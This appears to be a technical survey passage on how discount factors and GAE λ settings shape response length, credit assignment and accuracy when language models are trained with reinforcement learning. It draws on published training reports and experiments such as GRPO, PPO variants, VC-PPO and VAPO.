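The theorem describes Blackwell-optimal policies but does not prove that one exists. To prove existence, Ayoub and colleagues assume a finite set of policies. The difference between two policies' returns is a polynomial in γ of degree at most H − 1, so unless the returns are equal for every γ, they are equal at only finitely many values. A finite set of policies has finitely many pairs, so above some value of γ below 1, the ranking of the policies stays fixed. The *Blackwell discount factor* is the value above which the set of best policies no longer changes.

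With infinitely many policies, the values of γ at which the best policy changes can get arbitrarily close to 1. Suppose a model can choose any x between 0 and 1, where its success rate is 1 − x² and its successful attempts take 20 − 10x steps. Raising x from 0 shortens successful attempts in proportion to x, but lowers the success rate only in proportion to x². For γ close to 1, the best x is roughly 5(1−γ), which is above 0 for every γ below 1. At γ = 0.99, the best policy gives up about a quarter of a percentage point of success to save half a step. No single policy is best for all γ near 1, so none is Blackwell optimal.

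A language model's probabilities vary continuously, so its possible policies form an infinite set. Ayoub and colleagues avoid this problem by analysing the model when it always picks its most probable next token. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, there are finitely many such policies. But training optimizes the model's probabilities, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will reach the best policy in the finite set. The result shows that responses can be shortened without losing accuracy when γ is close enough to 1, but experiments are needed to determine whether a particular training run keeps its accuracy.

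The safe range of discounts also depends on the task. The 20-turn plan beat the 10-turn plan above γ = 0.960 because it was much more reliable. If the short plan succeeded 88% of the time instead of 60%, the long plan would win only above about γ = 0.9978, an effective horizon of about 445 turns. The closer the short plan's success rate is to the long plan's, the closer γ must be to 1 for the long plan to win.

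For any finite collection of tasks, developers could in principle choose a γ above the largest of the tasks' thresholds. But a single task with a near-tie can push that threshold very close to 1, and a new task may need a higher γ. Ayoub and colleagues also derive a general upper bound on the threshold, but it approaches 1 extremely fast as the number of states grows. Every possible partial text is a state for a language model, so the bound is no help in practice. Ayoub and colleagues instead lower γ until training accuracy begins to fall, and report much shorter answers at similar accuracy.

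### The same number per token and per turn

Everything so far holds for any definition of a step, but each threshold applies only to the definition used to calculate it. If a turn contains m tokens, a discount of γ per token amounts to γᵐ per turn. The table assumes turns of 200 tokens, counting only tokens that the model writes.

| γ per token | Equivalent γ per turn | Weight left after 20 turns | Effective horizon |
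|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.13 | practically 0 | half a turn |
| 0.999 | 0.82 | 0.018 | 5 turns |
| 0.99974 | 0.95 | 0.36 | about 20 turns |
| 0.9999 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 50 turns |

With a discount factor of 0.999, a reward 20 turns away keeps about 98% of its weight if the discount is applied per turn, but less than 2% if it is applied per token. In the choice between the 10-turn and 20-turn plans, the per-token discount would make the short plan's return about five times as high as the long plan's. The threshold of 0.960 per turn is equivalent to roughly 0.9998 per token.

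Per-token and per-turn discounts also encourage different kinds of brevity. A per-token discount reduces the value of later rewards with every token, so it favours shorter turns as well as fewer turns. A per-turn discount ignores the length of each turn, so it favours fitting more work into each one, for example by reasoning for longer before a tool call or sending several commands at once. Conversion between the two discounts is exact only when all turns have the same length.

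Comparing published horizons also requires care because "effective horizon" has more than one meaning. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) use it for a measure of a problem's difficulty, roughly how many steps an algorithm must search exhaustively before random continuations are enough to identify the best next action.

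### When a lower discount helps learning

Discounting can also improve the undiscounted score. Samiei and colleagues tested agents on collecting 40 rewards scattered around a grid, with up to 5,000 steps per episode. The agents collected the most with effective horizons of 16 or 32 steps, and 32 worked better when the rewards were more spread out. An agent that had learned perfectly with γ = 1 would have collected at least as much as the others, so the advantage of a shorter horizon must have come from the learning process.

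Overfitting is one explanation for why planning with a lower discount can produce a better policy. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied a planner that estimates from limited data how actions change the environment, then computes the best policy for that estimate. The planner uses a discount γ, which can differ from γ_eval, the discount that defines success. Holding rewards fixed, they counted the policies that could be optimal under some environment dynamics. At γ = 0, barring ties, only the policy that takes the largest immediate reward in each state can be optimal. As γ rises, the set of potentially optimal policies can only grow, and near 1 it includes almost every policy. A larger set gives the planner more chances to pick a policy that looks good only because of errors in the estimate.

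They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the planner's loss compared with the truly best policy is at most

(γ_eval − γ) · R_max / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + [2R_max / (1 − γ)²] · √[log(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / (2n)]

R_max is the largest reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and n is the number of samples for each action in each state. The first term is the loss from using a γ below γ_eval, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second term is the loss from estimation error, and it grows with γ and shrinks as n increases. The bound is therefore often lowest at an intermediate γ, and this best value rises as n increases.

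Jiang and colleagues confirmed this pattern in 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions each. Although they scored every policy with γ_eval = 0.99, the best planning discount was on average well below that at every amount of data they tried. It rose as the number of recorded trajectories increased from 5 to 50. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (2024) likewise supports shorter planning horizons, especially when the agent sees only part of the environment's state.

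Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found a more direct mechanism in critics that learn by comparing successive predictions. For a standard method of this kind, training with a lower γ produces exactly the same sequence of critics as training with γ_eval and adding the penalty

[(γ_eval − γ) / (2γ)] · V(s)²

provided that the rewards and the learning rate are rescaled to match. The penalty discourages large value estimates, which limits the damage from spurious ones. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 is equivalent to a penalty of about 0.021 times the squared estimate. In experiments, a lower discount helped most when data were scarce, when they covered the states evenly, and when the agent moved slowly between different parts of the environment.

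These results give developers a reason to try γ below 1 even when they want the highest undiscounted reward. They apply most directly to methods that learn a critic or a model of the environment. GRPO in its usual form learns neither, so it has no value estimates for a discount to regularize. Its credit assignment can still be noisy in long episodes, but a discount that reduces this noise also imposes the length tax.

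### The usual update has no objective of its own

The thresholds above describe the best policy for a discounted objective, but standard training does not follow the exact gradient of that objective. It omits the factor of γᵗ⁻¹ on the term for the action at step t (see the previous section). Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the update without this factor is not, in general, the gradient of any function.

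Their counterexample has two decisions and one reward. The policy continues at the first step with probability a, then chooses correctly at the second with probability b. It earns 1 only if it does both. Parameter θ₁ controls a, and θ₂ controls b. Writing a′ and b′ for the rates at which these probabilities change with their parameters, the two updates are:

| | Change to θ₁ | Change to θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
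| Exact discounted gradient | γa′b | γab′ |
| Usual update | γa′b | ab′ |

The order of differentiation does not matter for a smooth function, so the derivative of its gradient's first component with respect to θ₂ must equal the derivative of the second component with respect to θ₁. In the usual update, these derivatives are γa′b′ and a′b′, which differ whenever γ is below 1, so no function can have this update as its gradient. The mismatch is mild in this example because both updates still increase a and b.

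When some rewards arrive before the end of an episode, the mismatch can lead to the worst possible policy. In another example from Nota and Thomas, the policy must use the same probabilities for actions A and B at both of its decisions. At the first decision, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives −1. At the second, A gives −2 followed by 100, and B gives 2 followed by −100. Always choosing A is best at γ = 1, because its rewards total 99, and at γ = 0, because its first reward is higher. But at γ = 0, the usual update gives full weight to the immediate rewards at both decisions. B's advantage of 4 at the second decision outweighs A's advantage of 2 at the first, so training pushes the policy towards always choosing B. The exact gradient at γ = 0 would include only the first decision and so favour A.

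Nota and Thomas built these examples to show what can happen, and they acknowledge that methods using the shortened update often work well in practice. The problem disappears at γ = 1 and in one-step episodes. Their theorem covers the average update when the model trains on its own fresh attempts, so it does not rule out an objective for a single fixed batch of data, such as the one PPO optimizes between rounds of sampling. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the shortened update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted objective, which is consistent with how Schulman and colleagues used γ in GAE.

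Developers can avoid the mismatch by discounting the score of a whole response. Ayoub and colleagues multiply the reward for a correct answer by γ once for each reasoning token and give every token in the response the same discounted score. A plain policy-gradient update then follows the discounted objective exactly, and the thresholds for when a shorter policy is better apply directly. If developers instead discount separately from each token or turn, the mismatch remains and the thresholds are only a guide to what training will favour.

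## Training reports: which discounts developers use

Most developers who train language models with reinforcement learning use no discount. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1 and that researchers rarely explore other values. Their survey supports this with citations rather than a count, but individual technical reports mostly fit the pattern.

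### Why γ = 1 became the default

Yang and colleagues point out that finite episodes make γ = 1 permissible, but it is not necessarily the best choice. Lambert gives a reason to prefer it when training on human preferences: the reward is for the complete response, so giving earlier tokens less credit would be arbitrary. If a 2,000-token proof succeeds because of an idea in its first line, γ = 0.999 per token would still give the first token only about 14% as much credit as the last.

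OpenAI trained InstructGPT (2022), the first large-scale use of PPO on language models, in a bandit environment and applied no discount when estimating advantages. Later work on single responses is often undiscounted too. For example, *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on estimating the value of partial responses, uses a token-level MDP with γ = 1 and a terminal reward.

Lambert's argument is weaker for agents. He thinks discounting may become relevant again as models call tools, run code and browse the web, because these actions are separate decisions with different long-term consequences. Developers now do a lot of agent training. *GLM-5* (2026), for example, describes reinforcement learning on software engineering, terminal and search tasks.

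Developers also train many agents without discounting, partly by using group-based methods such as GRPO. *StraTA* (2026) notes that these methods give every action the reward for the whole attempt. DeepSeek used GRPO to train specialist models for DeepSeek-V4, then combined their skills in a single model through distillation, which trains one model to imitate others. The specialists' reward objective therefore shapes the final model only indirectly.

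### Documented settings

*T1* (2026) describes training a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks in a computer terminal. The developers used PPO with a critic and set both γ and λ to 1. The model receives its score, the number of automated checks passed divided by 20, on the last token. The critic therefore only has to predict the final score from an unfinished attempt.

Other developers leave the discount out of their formulas. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compares PPO and GRPO as two ways of estimating the gradient of the expected final reward. MiniMax's *Forge*, a post about the training system behind its M2.5 model, defines an action's advantage as the sum of all remaining rewards minus a baseline. In the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), every token's advantage is the reward for the response minus the average reward for responses to the same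 problem.

The clearest exception from a major developer is Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), a search agent trained with a discount on each step of a successful attempt. In the table, "none" under γ means that the published objective or advantage formula contains no discount, which is equivalent to γ = 1.

| Model or method | Unit | γ | λ | Reward | Episode limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
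| *T1* | Token | 1 | 1 | Checks passed ÷ 20, at the end | 84,000 tokens of context |
| Wei and colleagues, mathematics | Token | None | PPO: rises with length | Correctness of the final answer | 4,096 tokens, 1 turn |
| Wei and colleagues, terminal tasks | Token | None | PPO: rises with length | Outcome score at the end | 65,536 tokens of context, 64 turns |
| MiniMax | Step | None | None | Performance and speed | Context of up to 200,000 tokens |
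| *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* | Whole response | None | None | Outcome score, with a token budget | Maximum token limit |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi-Researcher | Step | Between 0 and 1 | None | Outcome score, discounted if correct | Context limit, with over 50 steps possible |

Moonshot AI replaces the outcome reward r at step i of a correct attempt with r · γ^(T−i), where T is the number of steps. The company uses this discount to encourage shorter, more efficient searches. Discounting only correct attempts avoids giving the model an incentive to stall before failing.

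The post gives no value for γ, so the strength of this pressure is unknown. The agent averages 23 reasoning steps per task. In a 23-step success, the first step would keep 80% of the reward at γ = 0.99 but only 32% at γ = 0.95. In a 50-step success, it would keep 61% at γ = 0.99 and 8% at γ = 0.95.

Some research methods, such as that of Ayoub and colleagues, also use discounting to shorten behaviour. *GROW* (2026) trains vision-language agents and applies γ at each environment step. Reducing γ has made some agents more efficient, but in other experiments, including those of Ma and colleagues, discounted models completed fewer tasks.

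Developers rarely test how a model would behave with a different discount, so the popularity of γ = 1 is weak evidence that it works best. It may have spread because it was the default. The later of the two Kimi documents differs from the earlier one in having an undiscounted objective, but it concerns a different model trained on a wider range of tasks, so the change is not evidence that discounting failed.

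Readers can also mistake a printed formula for evidence of discounting. Technical reports often give the general formula for GAE, which contains γ and λ even when they have no effect. *T1* gives this formula and then sets both to 1.

The settings in the table come from companies and researchers that publish their methods. The table does not include the settings Anthropic, Google or OpenAI uses to train its current models, so γ = 1 may be less common among the strongest models than in published work.

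### The end of the episode as the horizon

At γ = 1, the objective's horizon is the end of the episode, and developers cap the episode's length by limiting tokens, turns or context. A coding agent whose work passes the tests earns the full reward even if the program fails a week later, after the episode has ended.

Wei and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 tokens for a mathematics answer and up to 65,536 tokens of context for a terminal task. They used the same discount for both, although the second limit is 16 times as high. Even a mild discount per token would offset much of the increase. If a model wrote 65,536 tokens with γ = 0.9999, the first token would receive about 0.14% of the final reward. For it to receive 90%, γ would have to be about 0.9999984.

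A discount reduces credit gradually, whereas an episode limit has no effect until the model reaches it. With a limit of 4,096 tokens and γ = 1, a correct answer that ends at token 4,000 earns as much as one that ends at token 100. If unfinished answers score 0, a solution that needs 5,000 tokens earns nothing, so training cannot reinforce it.

Developers must also decide how to score an attempt that hits the length limit. Lambert writes that they commonly cap response length to use their hardware efficiently, but that a reward model can score cut-off text unpredictably. His solution is to score only responses that the language model ends itself and to penalize the others, which teaches the model to avoid reaching the cap.

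The software around a model can lengthen the horizon too. Moonshot AI found that a search agent without memory management could fill its context within 10 steps. A system that kept important information and discarded unneeded documents allowed the agent to continue for more than 50 steps. In an early test, a model trained with this system used 30% more steps and performed better.

An episode can even be longer than what the model reads at once. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) explains that coding tools may split a session when they summarize its history or pass work to another agent, and the resulting training samples can share one final outcome. *T1* likewise gives the final score to every chunk of an attempt. An action in an early chunk therefore gets credit for a result that appears only in a later one.

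Credit assignment remains a problem even with a long-horizon objective. MiniMax describes outcomes that depend on thousands of actions, and calls attributing them to specific tokens or tool calls in a 200,000-token context "statistically fragile". In methods with a critic, a fixed λ below 1 also limits how far back credit passes directly from a reward.

Wei and colleagues avoided a fixed span by making λ depend on the length H of the attempt:

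λ = 1 − 1/(αH)

Since γ = 1 in the objective, credit passes directly over roughly 1/(1−λ) tokens, which equals αH, where H is the attempt's length in tokens. The terminal-task runs used α = 0.5 and α = 1.5. For an attempt of 20,000 tokens, α = 0.5 gives λ = 0.9999 and a direct span of about 10,000 tokens. The observed final reward then has at least about 14% of the weight in the first token's advantage estimate, or 51% with α = 1.5, and the critic supplies the rest. With λ = 1, as in *T1*, the observed reward has full weight at every token.

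### Substitutes for a discount

Undiscounted training can lead to needlessly long attempts, but doesn't always. With γ = 1 and a single reward for success, a model gains nothing by finishing early, and some rewards encourage long attempts. The score in *T1* rises with each check passed, so a model can gain by working longer. In experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, the developers saw the number of turns grow uncontrollably and tried several ways of rewarding shorter attempts. They did not see the same growth in the 122-billion-parameter model and trained it without any such reward.

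The most direct remedy is to reduce the score for long responses. Yang and colleagues describe several versions:

- ThinkPrune gives zero reward to responses above a token limit and gradually tightens the limit.
- DAPO applies a penalty that grows with the length of the overrun.
- LCPO trains the model to respect a length target stated in the prompt.
- LEASH raises its penalty when responses exceed the target and lowers it when they are shorter.

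These penalties can be small relative to the reward for success. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) trains a search agent with a weight of 0.5 on accuracy and 0.05 on a DAPO-style length term that falls from 0 to −1. An overlong answer loses at most 0.05, a tenth of the maximum reward for accuracy, so a long correct answer still scores far more than a short wrong one, other things being equal. A discount has no such limit, because each extra step removes another fraction of the remaining reward.

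*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* describes Toggle, a method that alternates between two training phases. In one, the model can use the full token limit. In the other, a response must stay within a token budget to earn its reward, but only on problems where the model's average accuracy is already above a threshold. The developers set each problem's budget once, at the start of training, to a chosen percentile of the lengths of correct responses.

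This approximates the ordering in the Blackwell theorem, with success first and length second, but through an explicit rule. When the developers tested Toggle on an earlier model, K2 Thinking, it reduced output by 25% to 30% with a negligible effect on performance. Repeated checks and mechanical calculations became less common. The developers alternated the phases because models trained under rigid budgets often failed to use extra tokens when given them later.

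MiniMax adds a reward for speed, based on how much real time an attempt takes relative to other ways of completing the task, including time used by tools and helper agents. This gives the model a reason to run independent operations in parallel, whereas a per-token discount doesn't account for waiting time.

*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* uses a related measure for a main agent that delegates work. It limits the number of *critical steps*, which are the main agent's steps plus those of the slowest helper in each parallel group. If the main agent takes one step to start three helpers, which take 4, 6 and 10 steps, the total is 21 steps but only 11 are critical. A fourth helper in that group would add critical steps only if it took more than 10 steps.

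Penalties can also target specific kinds of waste. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* penalizes repeated text, failed tool calls and repeated calls to the same tool within one round, whether or not the attempt succeeds. It also penalizes parallel tool calls above a set number. A long attempt without these faults is not penalized, whereas a discount would reduce the credit for its early steps however useful they were.

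Some training systems favour attempts of certain lengths as a side effect. In *T1*, each training step starts 560 attempts, keeps the first 512 to finish and cuts off the rest so that a few slow attempts don't delay the whole batch. The developers acknowledge a mild bias against the longest attempts. Because the system drops these attempts instead of giving them low scores, it neither reinforces long successes nor penalises long failures.

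The way an optimizer averages tokens can have a similar effect. Lambert explains that standard GRPO averages the loss within each response before averaging across responses, so tokens in shorter responses get more weight. If two responses have the same advantage, each token in a 100-token response has ten times the weight of a token in a 1,000-token response. The update therefore reinforces short correct responses more strongly per token and penalizes long incorrect ones less per token, which can encourage long failures. Averaging over all tokens in the batch, or dividing by a fixed maximum length, gives every token the same weight.

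## Experiments on single responses: discounting tokens

A per-token discount could replace the length penalties that developers add to undiscounted training, but Yang and colleagues describe this use of γ as largely unexplored. The main controlled test comes from Ayoub and colleagues, whose Blackwell theorem predicts that a mild enough discount shortens answers without reducing accuracy. Other experiments keep γ at 1 and vary λ, the GAE parameter that sets how much an advantage estimate relies on the critic. A low λ can stop a final reward from reaching early tokens even when the objective has no discount.

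### Shorter answers at similar accuracy

Ayoub and colleagues trained four models using GRPO, with and without a discount. An attempt's score was

R = γᴷ · (correctness reward) + (formatting reward)

K is the number of reasoning tokens, which the model wrote between special tags. K excludes the tags and the final answer, and the researchers did not discount the formatting reward. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out tags that the answer checker needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

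A discount can also train a model to stop early so quickly that it loses the ability to reason. To slow this down, the researchers used a KL penalty and periodically replaced its reference model with the current one. This limited sudden changes without keeping the model close to its starting point.

Shorter attempts also give the optimizer fewer tokens to learn from. Where this mattered, the researchers changed the number of attempts per problem so that both versions trained on similar numbers of tokens. If discounting shortens attempts by 22%, for example, matching the token count takes about 28% more attempts.

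| Model | Test set | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
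| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 59.5% | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2% | 27.4% | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

The GSM8K and MATH results are the most reliable because they average three training runs per condition and ten evaluations of each trained model. Responses became 13% to 22% shorter, and accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points. Phi-4's responses to the harder problems became 33% to 43% shorter. Its accuracy rose on three of the four sets, but some of these sets are small. AIME 2025, a high-school math competition, has only 30 problems, so a gain of 5.3 points is fewer than two extra correct answers.

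The way the researchers chose γ limits what these comparisons can show. For each model, they tried several values, kept those with training accuracy at least as high as in the undiscounted run, and reported the one with the shortest responses. This rule ensured that the reported runs would show no loss of training accuracy, but the test sets provide new evidence because the researchers did not use them to choose γ. The test results show that a discount can shorten answers while keeping accuracy on new problems about the same, but not that a value chosen in advance would do so. Training accuracy also varies by chance, so the rule favours discounted runs that happened to go well. On the other hand, the researchers had tuned the other training settings for the undiscounted version.

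This selection leaves out a tradeoff that appeared in a sweep of discounts on a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B. Lower values of γ reliably shortened responses to GSM8K problems, but strong discounting also reduced accuracy, as the theory predicts when γ falls below the safe range for a task. The results table doesn't list the γ chosen for each model, so readers can't convert the results into effective horizons.

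### How GRPO changes the strength of a discount

Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) point out in *Learning When to Think* that GRPO can make a very mild discount act like a strong one. Suppose four attempts at an easy problem are all correct and use 100, 200, 300 and 400 reasoning tokens. At γ = 1, every score equals the group's mean, so the group has no effect on training. At γ = 0.9999, the scores range from 0.990 to 0.961, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns these tiny differences into advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. At γ = 0.99999, the advantages would be almost the same.

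These advantages are about as large as the +1 and −1 in an undiscounted group with two correct and two incorrect answers, so training can encourage shortening an easy answer as strongly as solving a harder problem. Kassenaar and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In the example, the largest advantage then falls to about 0.015, compared with 0.5 in the group with two incorrect answers.

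They also object that a discount doesn't adjust for a problem's difficulty. A correct answer that needs 5,000 tokens loses far more reward than one that needs 500, even if neither answer wastes any tokens. To address this, they have the model choose one of three modes with its first token. In the table, L is the number of tokens after that choice.

| Mode | Reward if correct | Token limit in training | Mode with the highest reward when L is |
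|---|---|---|---|
| NoThink | 1.3 × 0.99984ᴸ | 1,024 | Below about 800 |
| Short | 1.2 × 0.99994ᴸ | 3,000 | About 800 to 3,000 |
| Long | 1.0 | No mode limit | Above about 3,000 |

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters went from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens per response, while its accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. Responses became 76% shorter on the much easier GSM8K problems but only 12% shorter on AIME problems. The model mostly used the Long mode for hard problems, as intended.

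These savings came only partly from discounting. For the last third of training, Kassenaar and colleagues set every γ and all three base rewards to 1. The token limits and a term that discouraged overuse of any one mode then kept the modes distinct. The experiment therefore supports varying the incentive with difficulty, but it doesn't replicate the single-discount result on a larger model.

### Discounts and explicit length penalties

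A plain discount adapts to difficulty in one respect, by putting less pressure on the model to be brief on problems it rarely solves. Wrong answers score 0 at any length, so only successful attempts lose reward. If a problem's success rate is p and its successful attempts average L tokens, the expected loss is roughly (1−γ)pL for γ close to 1.

The Adaptive Length Penalty builds a similar adjustment into the reward. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) gives its formula as

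score = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − β · length · max(p̂, 1/G)

Here p̂ is the estimated success rate on the problem, G is the number of attempts and β sets the penalty's strength. When p̂ is at least 1/G, the average penalty is roughly β times the success rate times the average length, which closely resembles the expected loss from a discount with 1−γ = β. But the Adaptive Length Penalty, like any per-token penalty, also rewards giving up early.

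A discounted correct answer always scores above an incorrect one, whereas subtracting a large enough penalty can reverse that order. *SHAPE* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for a method that discounts each segment of reasoning separately, with a lower γ for longer segments. However, this guarantee applies to scores, while GRPO trains on advantages. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example in which a length penalty changes a correct answer's advantage from 1 to −0.17, so training makes the answer less likely.

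Discounting can have the same effect. Suppose three attempts succeed after 200, 200 and 2,000 tokens, and a fourth fails. At γ = 0.9997, the successes score 0.94, 0.94 and 0.55, and the group's mean is 0.61. The long correct answer is below the mean, so it gets a negative advantage, although its advantage would have been positive if it had been the only success.

The size of an explicit length penalty affects both accuracy and response length. *ExpThink* (2026) reduces the reward for correct answers that are too long. With this reward set to 0, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to write very short, mostly wrong answers, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 7.9%. A reward of 0.3 only partly restored accuracy. Compared with the method's default, a reward of 0.7 raised accuracy on most tests by 2 to 7 points but made responses more than 50% longer. A discount factor of γ ≈ 0.99991 per token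 would cut the reward for a 4,000-token answer to 0.7.

The effect of a length penalty also depends on how it is distributed across reasoning steps. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that a constant penalty for every step severely reduced accuracy on hard tests such as AIME. Spreading a total penalty evenly over the steps averaged 53.4% accuracy with 4,676 tokens. The paper's own method, which takes each step's progress into account, matched that accuracy with 3,486 tokens. A per-token discount can't distinguish useful steps from wasted ones.

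None of these experiments compares a discount with an explicit length penalty on the same model at matched strength. Ayoub and colleagues argue that small per-token penalties should produce the same ordering as a mild discount, with accuracy first and length second, but their experiments have no length-penalty baseline. The evidence therefore suggests that discounting is a workable way to shorten answers, but not that it works better than a length penalty.

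### How λ can limit credit when γ = 1

In PPO, the critic needs a target for its prediction at each token. Suppose γ is 1, the only reward R arrives at the last token, and the current token is n tokens before it. The target is then

λⁿR + (1−λ) · [V(sₜ₊₁) + λV(sₜ₊₂) + … + λⁿ⁻¹V(sₜ₊ₙ)]

In the critic's training target for a token n places before the end, the observed reward has weight λⁿ, and the critic's own predictions for later tokens make up the rest. At λ = 0.95 and n = 100, the reward contributes only 0.6% of the target, while the predictions for the next 20 tokens contribute nearly two-thirds. If those predictions are wrong, training largely reproduces their errors.

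| λ | Direct span, 1/(1−λ) | Reward's weight 100 tokens back | 1,000 tokens back | 8,192 tokens back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 tokens | 0.6% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 tokens | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.999888 | about 8,900 tokens | 99% | 89% | 40% |
| 1 | Whole response | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both γ and λ reduce the weight on later errors, but γ also changes the objective, while λ changes only the estimate of the advantage. Suppose two correct proofs take 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. At γ = 0.9995, they are worth about 0.61 and 0.37 from their first tokens, and a perfect critic would predict this difference. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.9995, both are worth 1. A perfect critic's error at each token would equal that token's effect on the chance of success, and later errors would average to zero, so the expected advantage would be correct at any λ. *Exploiting Tree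 Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) describes γ = 1 as a way to avoid penalizing long answers, which leaves λ to control the balance between bias and noise.

Real critics are inaccurate, and their errors can shorten responses even without a discount. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME-style problems with λ = 0.95 and γ = 1. The reward depended on the final answer and did not favour short responses, but response length collapsed early in training, and accuracy fell with it.

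They traced part of the failure to the critic's starting weights, which came from a reward model. A reward model learns to judge complete responses, so it tends to give low scores to unfinished ones. As a critic, it therefore predicted higher values as a response grew, whether or not the reasoning was improving. GAE added up these spurious gains and inflated the advantages of early tokens, which pushed the model towards shorter outputs. The other cause was the decay of the reward in the critic's target.

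### Separate settings for the critic and the policy

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, VC-PPO, first trains the critic on responses from a fixed model. During reinforcement learning, it computes the critic's targets with λ = 1, so the critic learns directly from final outcomes. It computes the policy's advantages with a lower λ, 0.95 by default, which makes them less noisy.

*VAPO* (2025), a later ByteDance method, keeps λ = 1 for the critic and introduces the length-dependent policy λ that Wei and colleagues adopted. It sets α to 0.05, so the policy's direct span is 5% of the response length. For a 10,000-token response, λ is 0.998 and the span is 500 tokens, compared with 20 tokens at a fixed λ of 0.95. For a 100-token response, λ is 0.8 and the span is 5 tokens.

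The table gives average accuracy on AIME problems. The two columns come from different training recipes, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Version | VC-PPO, 8,000-token context | VAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6% | 5% |
| Full method | 41.9% | 60% |
| Without separate λ values | 29.4% | 33% |
| Without critic pretraining | — | 11% |
| Without length-dependent λ | — | 45% |

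The VC-PPO figure without separate λ values is hard to interpret. In another test, Yuan and colleagues kept the critic's λ at 1 and varied the policy's. Accuracy was 34.3% at λ = 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. The last result matches the figure in the table, and two other scores for these versions are also identical. The version without separate values may therefore have used λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic. If so, the drop came from a noisy policy estimate rather than a decayed critic target. *VAPO* attributes its own 27-point drop to reward decay, which implies a critic λ below 1.

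The test of the policy's λ also shows that a policy can optimize for distant outcomes even when its advantage estimates draw directly on mostly nearby tokens. At λ = 0.95, the policy took most of its credit from about the next 20 tokens, yet it did far better than at λ = 1. The critic had learned from final outcomes, so its predictions could carry information about distant success back to an early token. VAPO relies on the critic even more heavily, because with α = 0.05 the final reward has a direct weight of only about two billionths in the first token's advantage estimate.

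### Later tests of λ

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) isolated the effect of the critic's λ more cleanly in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already sometimes solve, so a sound method should have reached a nearly perfect score. With the policy's λ fixed at 0.99, raising the critic's λ from 0.99 to 1 made training faster and more stable. With its λ at 0.99, the critic appeared to predict its targets almost perfectly, but only because those targets contained its own earlier predictions.

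Qi and colleagues then kept the critic's λ at 1 and changed the policy's. A fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but accuracy on new problems declined after an early peak. λ = 1 avoided the decline but learned more slowly. The best compromise was a length-dependent λ with α = 0.4, which leaves the final reward about 8% of its weight at the first token. They also applied their full recipe to two models with 30 billion parameters. The critic-based method they compared it with also used separate λ values and a length-dependent λ, so these larger runs don't test the effect of λ.

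Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.999888 for the policy on reasoning puzzles with a limit of 8,192 tokens. They chose the lower value so that the reward would keep about 40% of its weight at the first token of a full-length response. Even this small change clearly raised the training reward, though each setting had only two runs. Many earlier comparisons missed this range because they tested only λ = 1 and much lower values such as 0.95.

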